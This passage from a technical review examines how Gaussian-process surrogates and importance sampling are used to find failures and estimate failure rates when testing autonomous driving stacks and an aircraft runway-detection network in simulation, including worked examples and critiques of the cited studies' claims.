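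Five variables is still far fewer than a free trajectory has, and mapping a boundary is harder than finding one crash. In a space with d variables, the boundary is a surface with d − 1 dimensions. Tracing it with points spaced a tenth of each range apart takes roughly 10 points for two variables, 10,000 for five and 10^15 for the 16 or more in AdvSim. A smooth boundary needs fewer points because the Gaussian process interpolates between tests, but smoothness won't cut the number by a factor of a trillion.

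The team also evaluated the map against the same interpolated grid that supplied the test results, so a failure that fits between two grid points is missing from both the search and the reference data. In practice, GUARD needs 1,000 simulations per scenario, or about eight hours at 30 seconds each.

The map is most useful for comparing versions of a stack. The team made a more aggressive version of PLT, and GUARD's estimate of the failing share of the space rose from 18.5% to 24.0%. Unlike a single pass or fail score for the whole stack, the two maps also show where the old version passes and the new one fails. Any point in that region can be used as a test. In one of these tests, the aggressive planner changes lane into traffic joining from an on-ramp and crashes.

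### When finding nothing is evidence of safety

A search that ends without a failure may mean that the stack is safe or that the search was poor. Ghosh and colleagues gave a condition in 2018 that separates the two. If μ(x) is the predicted safety margin and σ(x) its standard deviation, the pessimistic estimate has to clear the threshold for every candidate in the space:

$$
\mu(x) - \lambda\,\sigma(x) > c \quad \text{for all } x
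$$

With several safety conditions, the combined estimate from their separate models has to clear the threshold. This requirement applies to the whole space, including candidates that nobody has run. Tu and colleagues point out that a single real failure makes it impossible to meet. A tester who finds a crash therefore still knows nothing certain about the rest of the space.

The guarantee also depends on the kernel. Suppose that the earlier stack, which fails only for gaps between 11 and 14 metres, passed at 10 and 15 metres with a smallest distance of 3 metres each time. The Gaussian process has a mean of 3 metres, a signal standard deviation of 2 metres and a length scale of 10 metres, and λ is 3.

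| Kernel | Standard deviation at 12.5 m | Lower bound at 12.5 m | Above the 1 m threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | 0.09 m | 2.7 m | Yes |
| Matérn, ν = 3/2 | 0.36 m | 1.9 m | Yes |
| Matérn, ν = 1/2 | 0.99 m | 0.0 m | No |

A tester using either of the two smoother kernels would certify a gap at which the stack crashes, while a tester using the roughest kernel would run another test after the same two passes. The data can't show which kernel is right, because both results are fully consistent with all three.

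Fitting the length scale makes this worse, because similar scores produce a long length scale and little uncertainty, as the two-test example showed. The model's uncertainty is therefore lowest after an uneventful search, which is when a tester most wants to know whether a narrow failure remains. Fixing a shorter length scale in advance, based on how quickly the stack's behaviour could plausibly change, is safer but takes more tests.

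Certification can require many tests. In the example, certifying a candidate from its nearest test alone requires a squared exponential correlation of at least 0.94, so the test must lie within about a third of a length scale. If the length scale is half of each variable's range, covering five variables this densely takes at least 1,300 tests, and covering 16 takes more than seven trillion. A Gaussian process can require fewer because it combines several nearby tests, but 75 queries are far too few to certify a trajectory search.

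Random testing gives weaker but sturdier evidence, since the bound from 3,000 passes in the first section holds whatever the shape of the score.

### From found failures to a rate

To turn the results of a targeted search into a failure rate, a tester has to correct for the targeting. Importance sampling does this by drawing motions from a distribution q that favours dangerous ones and weighting each result by how much rarer it is in traffic:

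$$
P_{\text{fail}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(\tau_i)}{q(\tau_i)}\,\mathbf{1}\{L(\tau_i)>\ell\}, \qquad \tau_i\sim q
$$

Suppose cut-ins at 12 metres make up 0.1% of all cut-ins in traffic, and the sampler picks them 20% of the time. Each of these tests then has a weight of 0.1% / 20%, or 0.005. If 20 of 100 tests are 12-metre cut-ins and all 20 crash, their estimated contribution to the crash rate is 20 × 0.005 / 100, or 0.1%, which matches their share of cut-ins in traffic.

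Importance sampling can need far fewer runs than ordinary sampling, which takes about 96/P_fail runs to estimate the failure rate to within 20% at 95% confidence. For a failure rate of one in a thousand, that is 96,000 runs, or 33 days at 30 seconds each. The ideal proposal distribution q would draw only failures, each in proportion to its frequency in traffic. Every importance weight would then equal the failure rate, so one run would be enough to find it. Building that q requires knowing in advance which motions fail, so the methods below use a Gaussian process to predict them.

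Feng, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, first guess which scenarios matter without testing the real system. They simulate a car that follows a standard formula for human car-following in every scenario, and keep the scenarios that are both common in traffic and dangerous for that car. They apply this to cut-ins with two variables, the gap and the difference in speed when the other car moves over. The frequencies come from 414,770 cut-ins recorded in Michigan. The library contains 342 of the 3,420 scenarios on their grid.

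The library is wrong wherever the tested vehicle and the formula behave differently, so the Gaussian process models only the difference between them. Each test shows whether the vehicle had an accident the formula did not predict, avoided one it did predict, or matched the formula. A plain Gaussian process blurs the sharp edge of the region where they disagree. The team therefore first fits a classifier that estimates the chance of disagreement, then a separate regression for each class. They choose the next test where a disagreement would add most to the variance of the final estimate, which favors scenarios that are frequent in traffic but that the current library seldom samples.

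The tested vehicle was a car-following model with adaptive cruise control and emergency braking, and an accident was defined as coming within 1 metre of the other car. To reduce the uncertainty to 20% of the accident rate, sampling from recorded traffic needed 190,000 tests and the original library needed 2,090. The adaptive version needed 121, made up of 50 initial tests, 50 chosen by the model and 21 for the estimate. Over 100 repetitions the average was again 121, with a standard deviation of 18, and every repetition needed fewer tests than the original library.

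The factor of 1,570 over sampling from traffic overstates the benefit. With two variables and a vehicle that responds the same way each time, a tester could run all 3,420 scenarios, weight each by its frequency and obtain the exact rate for the grid. The original library needs only 39% fewer runs than this, while the adaptive one reduces the number by a factor of 28. Running every scenario becomes impractical as variables are added, and *Evaluation of adaptive sampling methods in scenario generation for virtual safety impact* (2026) names importance sampling and active sampling as the usual alternatives.

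An estimate from 21 tests can also be precise but too low. It is precise because nearly all the tests land on known failures with similar weights. If the first 100 tests had missed a failure region, the last 21 would probably have given equally consistent results and too low a rate. Only a tenth of the final draws, about two tests, come from outside the library. In this study the estimate converged to the same rate as sampling from traffic, so the team evidently missed nothing important, but a tester with a real stack would not have that rate for comparison.

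### Three rules instead of one

Moss and colleagues build the search for missed regions into their method, Bayesian Safety Validation, which picks three tests in each round. The first is where uncertainty is high, with a preference for common situations that fades over time. The second is on the predicted boundary, where the failure probability is near one half. The third is drawn at random from the predicted failures, in proportion to how often they occur in operation.

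They measured what each rule contributes on an artificial problem with two separate square failure regions, one less likely than the other. Each version had 90 tests, and the results are averages over five runs.

| Rules used | Tests that failed | Error in the estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only | 4% | 4% |
| Boundary only | 41% | 94% |
| Predicted failures only | 71% | 22% |
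| Boundary and predicted failures | 44% | 25% |
| All three | 30% | 4% |

Used alone, the boundary rule kept refining the edge of one region, so it is a poor choice for estimating the failure rate even though 41% of its tests failed. GUARD's 200 initial tests reduce the risk of this. Testing only where uncertainty is high estimated the rate almost as well as using all three rules, but it found only a seventh as many failures. Mixing the rules therefore makes sense for a tester who wants both an estimate of the rate and a list of crashes to fix.

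The estimate takes no further simulations. The Gaussian process classifies a grid of 500 × 500 points as pass or fail, and the method adds up the frequencies of the failing points. With 999 tests on the two squares, the error was 0.7%, compared with 17% to 27% when the same Gaussian process was trained on evenly spread or random tests. On an easier problem with three round regions, evenly spread tests did about as well.

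In the real application, a neural network finds the runway in camera images as an aircraft lands. The search varied the angle of descent and the distance to the runway, and the network missed the runway in 571 of 999 simulated images, or 57%. Weighting each position by how often a plane would be there gave an estimated failure rate of 0.58%, so reporting the 57% as the failure rate would have overstated it about a hundredfold. Ordinary sampling would have found about six failures in 999 images.

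Moss and colleagues describe importance sampling as unbiased, but this holds only when it weights results from the real system. Their grid contains the surrogate's predictions instead, so a region that the Gaussian process wrongly marks as safe counts as zero. For systems that respond randomly, the method does weight the observed results. The grid is practical only for a few variables, and the team says it may not scale. They set the frequency of each condition by hand, with descent angles centred on 3 degrees, and suggest learning these frequencies from flight data.

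### Choosing among recorded scenes

Sinha and colleagues treat the 44,911 recorded scenes as representative of traffic and count each equally, so they don't have to assume how often each scene occurs. They estimate the share of scenes in which the planner would come close to an accident. One neural network summarizes each scene's road layout, traffic and vehicle motion in 512 numbers, and another compresses these to 12, which serve as the search variables. Each scene's score is a low value of the time to collision across its 32 simulated continuations in the data set. The team set the threshold at 0.43 seconds so that 1% of scenes, about 450, count as failures.

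The Gaussian process predicts each scene's score and, from that, the probability p(x) that the scene is a failure. The product p(x)(1 − p(x)) is largest when the outcome is most uncertain. The search simulates the scenes that would most reduce the average of this product over all scenes, so it tends to pick scenes that resemble many others and lie far from those already tested. It can also simulate only 5 of a scene's 32 continuations, which takes 5/32 of the compute. As in the multi-fidelity searches described earlier, the method divides the expected benefit by the compute required.

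The search is limited to 50 full simulations, 20 of them random. The method then draws about 2,250 scenes for full simulation, with a probability that rises steeply with the predicted chance of failure, and weights the results. Almost all of the computation therefore goes into estimating the failure rate. In the table, relative variance is the variance of the estimated rate divided by the square of the true rate.

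| How the scenes were ranked for the final draw | Failures found | Relative variance |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 4.8% | 0.135 |
| Model of scene difficulty from earlier simulations | 5.1% | 0.054 |
| Cross-entropy method | 9.6% | 0.044 |
| Gaussian process, random tests | 36.8% | 0.057 |
| Gaussian process, chosen tests | 38.8% | 0.010 |
| Gaussian process, random tests, both costs | 46.0% | 0.014 |
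| Full method | 51.1% | 0.009 |

The full method finds about one failure for every ten simulations, compared with one for every hundred using random scores. Most of this gain comes from fitting a Gaussian process. Choosing the tests cleverly adds two percentage points when only full simulations are available and five with both kinds of simulation. It helps more with estimating the failure rate, where it cuts the variance by a factor of six with full simulations only.

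The paper's method reduces variance by a factor of about 5 compared with drawing scenes with equal probability, not the factor of 15 the paper claims over ordinary sampling. The paper's baseline drew scenes according to random scores, which gave them uneven weights and added variance. Its reported relative variance was 0.135, whereas drawing 2,250 scenes with equal probability should give about 0.044. Equal-probability sampling would need about 11,600 simulations to match the variance of the paper's method.

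To check variety, the team displayed five scenes that each method selected. Those from the full method included busy intersections, pedestrians and cyclists, while those from random selection differed mainly in the type of road. Five scenes per method are weak evidence, but the share of failures found supports it.

This method chooses which scene to simulate but does not perturb the motion within it, so it would suit the step before a trajectory search, when a tester has thousands of recordings but can run searches in only a few dozen.

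### Why whole trajectories are harder

The failure rates above are for two variables or a fixed collection of scenes. Estimating a failure rate for a search that sets an acceleration and a steering value at every time step requires the frequency p of every possible combination in real traffic. There are enough recorded cut-ins to estimate how often a gap and a speed difference occur together, but far too few to estimate the joint frequency of 160 accelerations and steering values. p would therefore have to come from a learned traffic model, and such models are weak at predicting unusual behaviour.

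The weights also become unstable when the sampler shifts variables that don't affect whether the stack fails. Suppose it shifts 20 independent, normally distributed accelerations by half a standard deviation each, and all of them are irrelevant. The estimate is still correct on average, but it needs at least 148 times as many runs to reach the same precision as without the shifts, because each one multiplies the average squared weight by 1.28. With 160 such variables, the factor exceeds 10^17. A trajectory sampler would have to leave every irrelevant variable unshifted, and 75 queries are too few to identify them.
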